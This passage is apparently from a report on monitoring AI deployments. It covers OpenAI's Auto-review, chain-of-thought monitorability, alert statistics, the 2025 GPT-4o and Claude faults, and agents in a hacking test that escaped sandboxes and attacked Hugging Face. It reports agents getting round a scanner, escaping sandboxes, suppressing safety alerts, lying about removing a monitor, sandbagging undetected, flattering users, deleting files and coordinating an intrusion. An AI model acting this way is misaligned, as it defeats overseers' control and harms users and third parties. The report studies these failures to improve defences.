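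Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7. After the denials, the agent found a safer alternative in 4 cases and asked the user in the other 3. Employees would therefore have had 3 interruptions instead of 720.

Real traffic contained too few dangerous actions for safety testing, so the researchers added artificial cases. Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent would have transferred data, weakened security or done something irreversible. It denied 99.3% of actions that hostile text had induced the agent to request, such as sending out secrets. When the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, the second rate fell to 90.2%, although they considered most of the missed cases too minor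 to block.

At the reviewer's recall of 90.3%, an agent that made three separate dangerous requests would have a 26% chance of getting at least one approved, rising to 87% with 20 requests. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews of the same turn. This limits how long an agent can keep trying, but it can't help if the reviewer approves the first request.

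Auto-review never examines the 93% of actions that stay inside the sandbox, and the reviewer can't read the agent's hidden reasoning. Red-teamers also misled the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review isn't a defence against scheming, because a model that hides its intentions can make a dangerous request look harmless. So OpenAI still needs the slower monitor that reads whole sessions.

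### Pausing a long-running model

A harmful plan may consist of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI had this problem with an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company paused the model and how it restored access.

In one evaluation, the model had to improve the training of a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for submitting them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then submitted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited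 it. A later alert could not have made the results private again.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. After a scanner blocked its first attempt, the model found a way past it. The model openly stated its purpose in both its messages and its reasoning. A check that considered each action separately could miss this plan, but a monitor that read the whole sequence would have seen those statements.

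OpenAI paused internal use of the model, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long rollouts. It then added a monitor that reads the sequence of actions while the session is running and can pause it. The user receives an alert and decides whether the agent may continue. This is faster than waiting for the session to end, but the user wants the task finished and may not understand the warning.

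Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The misses included an agent that connected to other machines without good reason and tried to reach some belonging to other employees. Another agent tried to end every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, and failed only because the command timed out. This seems more serious than the outcome suggests, because the same command could take effect on a healthier machine.

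The replay is limited evidence about new kinds of failure, because OpenAI had developed the safeguards in response to incidents like the ones replayed. In July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. This covers the limited deployment, not research workloads without such a monitor.

### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

OpenAI has good reason to include the chain of thought in its session monitoring. An agent might delete a log to save space or to hide a mistake, and its reasoning may be the only evidence of its motive. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and answers.

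Researchers also knew that this advantage might not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed, called the method promising but possibly fragile. It recommended that developers consider how their decisions, including those about training, affect monitorability. If a grader penalises a model for writing about cheating, for example, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI therefore tries to keep graders from seeing models' reasoning, but it has accidentally exposed the reasoning of several models. Its analyses found no clear loss of monitorability in those cases, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

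GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was a larger setback. Its system card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability here means how much incriminating information the chain of thought contains when the model misbehaves. Forkast reports that controllability, a measure of how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra. OpenAI had earlier presented models' lack of control as reassuring, and its researcher's reply about evasive attacks relied on that lack of control.

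When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) emphasises that these findings come largely from tests with such instructions. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, which suggests that evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. However, its standard tests without such instructions also showed a decline, so the problem isn't limited to models told to evade monitoring.

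The decline also complicates the evidence that Astra behaves better. In the replayed Codex tasks, the monitor raised about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour by Astra as by GPT-5.6 Sol. It would do the same if the two models misbehaved equally often but its recall fell from 80% for Sol to 40% for Astra. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra, so some of the improvement is probably real, but the flags alone can't show how much.

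The causes are less clear. Astra uses a looped design that lets it repeat some of its internal computation before writing the next word, so more of its reasoning can happen without appearing in text. Forkast links this design to less readable reasoning. Several experts told Fortune (2026) they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

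How much a chain of thought reveals also depends on who reads it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a study in which how well reasoning text helped predict whether an answer was correct varied substantially with the strength of the reader. A stronger monitor might therefore recover some of what OpenAI has lost with Astra, but it can't read reasoning the model never wrote down.

OpenAI responded by calling for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. It also extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all use of Astra with tools outside the company, which it said took significant compute. In August, it estimated that its newer monitoring of research workloads used about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored.

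### Agents that turned off monitoring

In October 2026, two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened the monitoring in software they were working on during ordinary engineering tasks. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* dates the cases to October 3 and 6.

In the first case, an employee had told a GPT-6.1 Sol agent not to post messages on Slack. The agent decided that this rule didn't apply to automatic safety alerts, then reversed that decision and suppressed them. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them. In the second case, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a monitor while moving software to a new setup. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said no.

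Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that neither case received the highest severity rating, P0, and that nothing stopped either session automatically. P0 is the only level that pages OpenAI's security team immediately. A missing monitor causes no direct damage, which may explain the lower rating, but it can keep the company from noticing much worse behaviour later. OpenAI had also seen several cases in which an agent that was still monitored launched other agents or programs unmonitored.

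OpenAI already required Auto-review for all internal Codex use and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures. Auto-review may have failed because the changes were ordinary edits inside the sandbox, which it doesn't check. OpenAI has since given the reviewer specific instructions to protect monitoring. It also plans to automatically shut down workloads that don't meet its monitoring requirements.

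OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the agents failed to understand why monitoring mattered or were inclined to avoid it. OpenAI plans to compare the agents' behaviour in paired tests, rerun the agents from the same point and examine their internal activations.

The company also now reviews internal coding sessions before they end. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* reports that by late October, the monitor checked sessions after every turn and whenever an agent condensed its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is working towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. In the six-hour session, such checks could have detected the leaked password within about half an hour, plus review time, but too late to prevent the leak.

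## Faulty releases that tests and dashboards missed: GPT-4o and Claude in 2025

A monitor that checks one session at a time can miss a fault that makes millions of answers slightly worse. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of faults that their tests had missed. OpenAI had trained a model that flattered its users, and Anthropic had introduced three bugs into the software that runs its models.

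### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI updated it every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how one of these updates made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It praised users, confirmed their doubts, or encouraged their anger and impulsive plans.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. During this kind of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,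 attributes the fault more simply to too much weight on short-term feedback.

Offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares the results with the old version's, also looked good. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress.

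The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so the test partly measured what the training had rewarded. A larger test would have measured more precisely how much users liked the answers, but it wouldn't have shown that the answers were bad for them.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the updated GPT-4o "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody had listed sycophancy as something to check. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than these impressions and released the update.

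The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. People noticed the excessive praise by the weekend, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). By Sunday, OpenAI agreed that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, as the quickest way to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version gradually, over about 24 hours, because a sudden switch could have caused new problems. Free users got the old version back first, according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

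Five days is fast for a fault that no test had measured, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. One Reddit user wrote that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine (Infobae, *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores*, 2026).

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was an expert's impression. It also added sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an early trial for volunteers. Because it had not announced the April update in advance, it promised to explain the known limitations of even small updates. It has since begun replaying real conversations to forecast a model's behaviour before release.

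OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with the new criteria. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model had become worse at truthfully reporting what it had done and at asking permission before it acted. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). However, OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny that month because its agents had broken out of test environments, so the 2025 criteria may not have been the main reason for the cancellation.

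In a smaller update in October 2026, OpenAI measured a trade-off and accepted it. The update made GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, briefer and less flattering. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures, and that its score on a mental health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The new score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old score was equally uncertain, the drop is about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real. OpenAI published these results but no comparison of how much the two versions flatter users, so outsiders can't check whether the update reduced flattery.

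### Three bugs in Claude at the same time

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that affected only some requests and left the models unchanged, whereas the GPT-4o update changed the model for everyone. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips and offers it through its own service as well as Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and the bugs' effects varied by chip and service.

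| Bug | Effect | Models | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long prompts | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; fix began September 4 |
| Output corruption | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
| Compiler | The most probable next token sometimes disappeared from the choices | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | From August 25 or 26; last known fix September 12 |

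The routing bug at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The share never exceeded 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. This is far higher than the share of requests misrouted because each person sends many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of at least one error. The errors were actually concentrated on certain users because the system usually sent follow-up messages to the same server as before, so some people had a bad experience for hours while others saw nothing wrong.

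The compiler bug was the hardest to find. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround, believing that it had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. This method occasionally returned completely wrong results, depending on details such as how many requests the chip was processing together and whether debugging tools were switched on.

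Anthropic's public notices show that it came to understand the problem gradually. In an early notice, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that Opus 4.1 had been degraded for some requests for 56.5 hours between August 25 and 28. Anthropic had already undone the change for that model. The dates and models suggest this was the output corruption bug, which affected Sonnet 4 for another five days. On September 9, Anthropic listed two resolved bugs in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Three days later, it added that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

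### Why the tests did not show the bugs

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual ones until late in the month. Its engineers ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, and tried changes on a small "canary" group of users first. Anthropic says the evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations.

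A rough calculation shows that random variation in benchmark scores can hide misrouted requests. Suppose a model solves 70% of 500 benchmark problems. Chance alone moves that score by about 2 percentage points from one run to the next. If the model solves only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the overall score by 0.08 points. Even misrouting 16% lowers it by only 1.6 points. A benchmark run on separate, correctly configured servers would show no drop.

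Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers may read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the answers they needed to reproduce a bug. Relaxing the rules would have helped but would have exposed private conversations. Counting failures by server type would have exposed much less, but someone would first have had to suspect that server type was a cause.

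Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and promised tools for investigating user reports while preserving users' privacy.

These faults lowered the quality of answers, and the postmortem doesn't report any dangerous ones. A safety fault could be missed in the same way. Suppose a new group of servers starts without its safety classifier and receives 0.8% of traffic. On a service with 1 million requests an hour and a flag rate of 0.05%, flags would fall from 500 an hour to 496, which nobody would notice. Safety faults are also harder to find through user reports. Users complained about bad code and strange characters, but someone who receives a working recipe for a poison has no reason to complain.

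### What a dashboard tracks

A dashboard is a set of charts that staff use to follow live traffic. Software adds up the logged requests for each hour and calculates a few rates, which are more useful than raw counts because traffic rises and falls during the day. The flag rate and the refusal rate cover all traffic, while grader scores usually come from a sample. User reports include thumbs-down ratings and complaints.

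A single chart is not enough to identify a fault. A rising flag rate can mean that more people are asking for dangerous help, that a new classifier is too sensitive, or that the model has begun to comply with requests it used to refuse. If refusals fall at the same time, the last explanation becomes more likely. A falling flag rate can be good news, or it can mean that a classifier has stopped working.

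Each log entry should therefore record the model version, server type and product, so that staff can chart each separately. In the example with the missing classifier, the faulty servers receive 8,000 requests an hour and should produce about 4 flags. The probability of getting zero flags by chance is about 2% for one hour and about 6 in a million for three hours. Staff can therefore spot the fault the same morning on the chart for that server type, though it isn't visible on the overall chart.

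OpenAI used such a breakdown to trace its models' odd habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the goblins asked colleagues to include the word in a check of verbal habits. The rate did not seem alarming, so OpenAI did little about it until goblins appeared even more often in GPT-5.4's responses.

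OpenAI then split the traffic by the personality users had chosen for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. A reward signal meant to make that personality playful caused the habit, because it tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's own answers as training examples.

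The goblin habit was harmless, but a more serious one could spread through training in the same way. No evaluation had failed, and the habit grew over several releases. If a rate rises by 2% a week, it will nearly triple in a year, but week-to-week comparisons will probably never raise an alarm. A dashboard should also compare current traffic with a fixed baseline, such as the first month of an earlier model.

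### How to set an alert limit

Nobody can watch hundreds of charts, so software compares each one with a limit and alerts staff when the count exceeds it. Neither company's postmortem gives its limits, but the standard method is simple. If a service receives *N* requests an hour and each has a probability *f* of being flagged independently of the others, the expected number of flags and its standard deviation are

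*Nf* and √(*Nf*(1 − *f*)).

With 1 million requests in an hour and a flag rate of 0.05%, the expected number of flags is 500 and the standard deviation is about 22. Engineers often set the alert limit three standard deviations above the expected number ("three sigma"), which here is about 567. An hour with 540 flags would not cause an alert.

The same rule is much less sensitive for rare harms. If a harm normally occurs 10 times an hour, the standard deviation is about 3.2 and the limit is 19.5, so the count must double to 20 to exceed it. Rare harms still need their own charts, because if staff watched only the total of 500 flags, this one harm would have to rise from 10 to about 77 before the total reached its limit.

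Separate charts also bring more false alarms. With the upper limit set at three sigma, a chart exceeds it by chance in about 0.135% of hours, or about once a month. A dashboard with five measures for eight model versions, five server types and five languages has 1,000 charts. If they vary independently, they will produce about 1.35 false alarms an hour, or 32 a day. False alarms are more frequent for rare harms, because small counts are skewed upwards. A harm that averages 10 cases an hour will by chance reach 20, which is over the limit, in about 0.35% of hours.

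Raising the limits to four standard deviations reduces false alarms across the 1,000 charts to about one every 32 hours. Sensitivity falls slightly for flags, whose limit rises from 567 to 589. For the rare harm, the count must reach 23 instead of 20.

Longer time windows detect smaller increases, since chance variation averages out. The table shows three-sigma limits for both examples.

| Window | Flags expected | Alert limit | Rise needed | Cases of rare harm expected | Alert limit | Rise needed |
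|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 500 | 567 | 13% | 10 | 20 | 100% |
| 1 day | 12,000 | 12,329 | 2.7% | 240 | 287 | 20% |
| 1 week | 84,000 | 84,869 | 1.0% | 1,680 | 1,803 | 7% |

However, a long window can miss a short burst. If the rare harm jumps to 30 cases in one hour and then returns to normal, the hourly count is far over its limit, but the daily total rises only from 240 to 260. Developers therefore use several windows at once, such as an hourly window to catch sudden failures and a weekly one to catch slow changes.

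A rate is the wrong thing to monitor for some very rare and serious harms. GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in what OpenAI called a handful of cases, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. Users had given the model full access to their computers without a sandbox, and it accidentally erased their home folders while trying to set up a temporary folder. OpenAI had predicted from simulations that GPT-5.6 would take more actions of this kind than GPT-5.5.

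The first public complaints that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted files seemed like weak evidence. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026) cautioned that no reliable statistics showed the model was at fault. The engineer Bruno Lemos had also blamed the first case on the user's settings, but then the model deleted his own company's production database, as Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare* reports. A handful of cases would not noticeably change any rate on a dashboard, so for irreversible harm, a single credible report should be enough to start an investigation. A single flag from a grader should not be enough, because even an accurate grader would produce many false positives a day.

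### Why real traffic exceeds the limits more often

The formula assumes that the underlying flag rate is constant and that requests are independent, and neither is true. Students ask about chemistry before exams, and a poisoning in the news leads thousands of people to ask about the same substance. Users also rephrase questions that were flagged. If each of them does so until they have triggered five flags, an hourly count that averages 500 has a standard deviation of 50 instead of 22.

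Suppose the true flag rate varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 10%. On a count of 500, this adds a standard deviation of 50 to the 22 that comes from chance. Because the two are independent, their squares add up:

√(22² + 50²) ≈ 55.

Counts would then exceed the limit of 567 in about 11% of hours, or two to three times a day. A correct three-sigma limit would be about 664, so flags would have to rise by a third before anyone received an alert.

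Longer windows help less against this kind of variation, because a news story or an exam season can last for days. If the daily average also varies by 10%, the limit for a day is about 30% above normal instead of the 2.7% in the table. Developers can remove regular variation, such as that from nights and weekends, by comparing each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks, but this doesn't remove variation caused by news.

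### Control groups and staged releases

The developer can make a better comparison by randomly assigning some users to the new version and the rest to the old one over the same period. Exams and news then affect both groups equally, so a lasting difference between them probably comes from the new version. The developer should assign versions by user instead of by request, because some faults appear only over a long conversation.

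In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group of users and enlarges it only if nothing looks wrong, for example from 1% to 10%, then 50%, then everyone. This limits the damage and improves the comparison. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a 1% stage would still have reached 5 million people a week, but the other 495 million would have kept the old version.

Detecting a fault in a small group takes time. On the example service, 1% of traffic produces 5 flags an hour, or 120 a day. The three-sigma limit for a day is 153, so the developer could detect a rise of 27% or more after one day. The harm that occurs 10 times an hour on the whole service would occur once every ten hours in the group. If its rate doubled, the count would reach the three-sigma limit only after about 90 hours, with 18 cases instead of the expected 9. A developer who waits an hour at each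 stage will therefore find crashes and other obvious faults, but not a rare harm.

A longer trial of GPT-4o with the same measures wouldn't have been enough either, because the test group rated the model well and would probably have kept doing so. Volunteers or testers with several days to use the model might have noticed the flattery, and a sycophancy grader would almost certainly have measured it.

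Staged release can also miss faults that arise from a combination of changes. The routing bug affected few requests for over three weeks, until a separate change to the servers made it about 20 times as common. Each of the changes to GPT-4o had looked beneficial on its own. One remedy is to keep a small control group of users on the old software for a month or more, so that the developer can measure the combined effect of all the changes since. Keeping the group small limits how many users have to wait for improvements and security fixes.

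Rolling back a release is easy only if the developer has kept the old version ready to run and knows which change to undo. OpenAI knew immediately which change to undo, but the rollback still took a day. Anthropic took much longer because it first had to separate three bugs with overlapping symptoms.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Half a year after its postmortem, Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes made between March 4 and April 16, 2026, which again affected different users at different times. This time the faults were in the product built around the models, so testing a model directly would not have found them.

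In one deliberate change, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses made the program seem frozen. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users disliked the trade-off, and Anthropic reversed the change after about a month.

Another change was meant to save money by deleting the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a Claude Code session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program deleted older reasoning at every later turn as well, and Claude kept working without its earlier reasons for the approach it had chosen. The code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Tests seldom include an hour's break, and two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company. One of them changed how the program displayed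 the model's reasoning, which hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause, and now wants more of its employees to use exactly the version that customers have.

The third change was an instruction to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no loss of quality in several weeks of testing. During the investigation, it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. Drops this small are easy to miss. If a model solves 70% of its problems, a developer needs about 4,200 attempts with each version for a drop of 3 percentage points to equal three standard deviations.

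Fortune (2026) reported that by then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions. If a change might make the model less capable, Anthropic also rolls it out gradually, with a "soak period" (a fixed time in limited use) before the next stage.

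## Alerts that did not stop an evaluation: OpenAI and Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the internet and broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI's security tools had already raised alerts on June 27 and July 5 about the same kind of test.

Most of the evidence comes from two documents published on August 26. OpenAI's technical report describes the alerts and the company's response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and why. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or response, so the account of who saw which alert comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

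### The conditions of the test

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests from customers. It also replaced its products' instructions, which encourage a model to stay within bounds, with shorter general ones. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

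Switching off the classifiers made sense, because they would have hidden the ability OpenAI wanted to measure. But a monitor that only alerts staff doesn't change what a model can do, so OpenAI could have kept one running. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of its employees' coding agents, but it had focused less on research workloads such as this test.

The agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct internet access. They could fetch software packages from an internal server running Artifactory, and many research workloads used the same credential to log in. Agents discovered that they could leave text on the server for other agents to read, and they used it as a message board. A shared credential presumably also slows an investigation, because the server's logs show one account for thousands of agents.

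Many of the tasks may have had no solution. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR cites a higher estimate from the benchmark's creators, who think that 30% to 40% of the tasks, or about 270 to 360, are impossible to solve with the intended weakness. Both figures can be right if models solved at least 70 of those tasks another way.

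OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join the message board as their tasks got harder and they reasoned for longer. A developer could remove every task that no model has solved, but would lose the tasks that best distinguish a stronger model from its predecessors. It might be better to let agents report that a task is impossible and give them credit when they are right.

In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that models attacked infrastructure outside the task less than a hundredth as often when they ran with its products' harness and instructions. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but a hundredfold reduction may not be enough in a test of this size. About 700 agents took part in the attack. A hundredth of that is seven, and a single agent can post a method that hundreds of others copy.

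### June 27: an alert with a known cause

OpenAI says on its website that in late May, a month before the first alert, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The company did not yet understand what this meant for containing its agents.

On Saturday, June 27, a security tool detected a port sweep in the research environment. A port sweep systematically checks which services other machines offer, and often comes before a break-in. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call response staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons or say who made the final decision.

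One plausible reason the alert did not stop the evaluation is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. Security staff at an AI company probably see many alerts caused by such tests, most of them harmless. In this case, the responders had traced the alert to a test, but the activity was still unsafe because the agents were scanning OpenAI's own network, which was not their target.

They also don't appear to have known how much access the agents had. On the evening of June 26, agents had gained administrator rights on Artifactory, and over the next week they used them to run their own commands on the server.

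### July 5: a shutdown and a restart

Late on July 4, the agents' heavy traffic made Artifactory unavailable. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised user account, unauthorised storage areas and plugins that could run commands. They concluded that somebody had taken over the server with administrator rights, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

This time OpenAI stopped the activity, but only briefly. A rebuilt server was online about five and a half hours after responders opened a security incident. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make. According to METR, OpenAI approved a restart of the experiments on July 7.

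Staff had fixed the faults they knew about. The team in May and the responders on June 27 had both seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know about it or understand its significance, so OpenAI treated the incident mainly as a weakness in one piece of software. Nothing in its account suggests that the company had made the agents less inclined to look for a way out.

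The repairs held for about three hours after the first agents in METR's records started running. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents reached a public website through a different weakness in Artifactory. By that afternoon they had a new message board.

OpenAI could have restarted with a small trial, as developers do in a staged release. Instead, it launched tens of thousands of agents within a few days. About 1,200 agents joined the message board. If the total was 30,000, that was 4%, so a trial with 100 agents would have included about four like them. Those four might have behaved differently without hundreds of others to talk to, but staff could have read all 100 transcripts for attempts to reach the internet.

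### July 11 to 13: an intrusion without an alert at OpenAI

At 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11, a Hugging Face server returned internal configuration data to one of the agents. By 16:07, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. Over the weekend they reached several of the company's clusters and took credentials, private data and source code. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board during the days it studied.

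OpenAI's report mentions no alert between July 5 and July 19. OpenAI staff could have stopped the runs during the attack, but apparently nobody knew there was a reason to.

The agents didn't warn anyone either. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered telling a human, none of which did. Some thought reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no way to do it. A tool for reporting problems would be easy to add to a harness. Most agents would probably ignore it, since many recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway. But with 1,200 agents on the board, one report would have been enough to start an investigation.

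The largest interruption came at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. It was unrelated to any known alert. METR suspects that some outside process ended these agents' runs, but it doesn't know which. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort through its security records, and a connection between several signals revealed the intrusion. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The early actions took place on other companies' systems. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last action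 came at 14:14 UTC on July 13, after the security team had cut network access. That was almost two and a half days after the first leak of data. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

Safety classifiers also hindered the investigation, although the attacking agents had run without them. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines.

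### July 16 to 20: two investigations of one attack

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. It knew that autonomous agents were responsible but not which model they used. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the contact to July 16. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents on either date, and ExploitGym runs were still active three days later.

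The next alert came on Sunday, July 19, when a security tool detected unusual activity by accounts connected to Artifactory. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The table lists the main events of that day.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The security tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents steal access tokens and read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine that runs Artifactory |
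| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |

Responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, and the agents made their most serious advances during that time. The agents read secrets that included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert, although OpenAI doesn't report that they interfered with the tool. The alert came at about 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, and OpenAI doesn't say when a person first read it. All three alerts came on weekends, when fewer people who know a particular experiment are likely to be at work.

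Some of the damage on July 19 happened because no one had noticed the agents' earlier activity. Agents had stolen a key from Artifactory on July 13 and left copies behind. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a different internal model found the copies during a separate test on July 19 and used them to create a new administrator credential.

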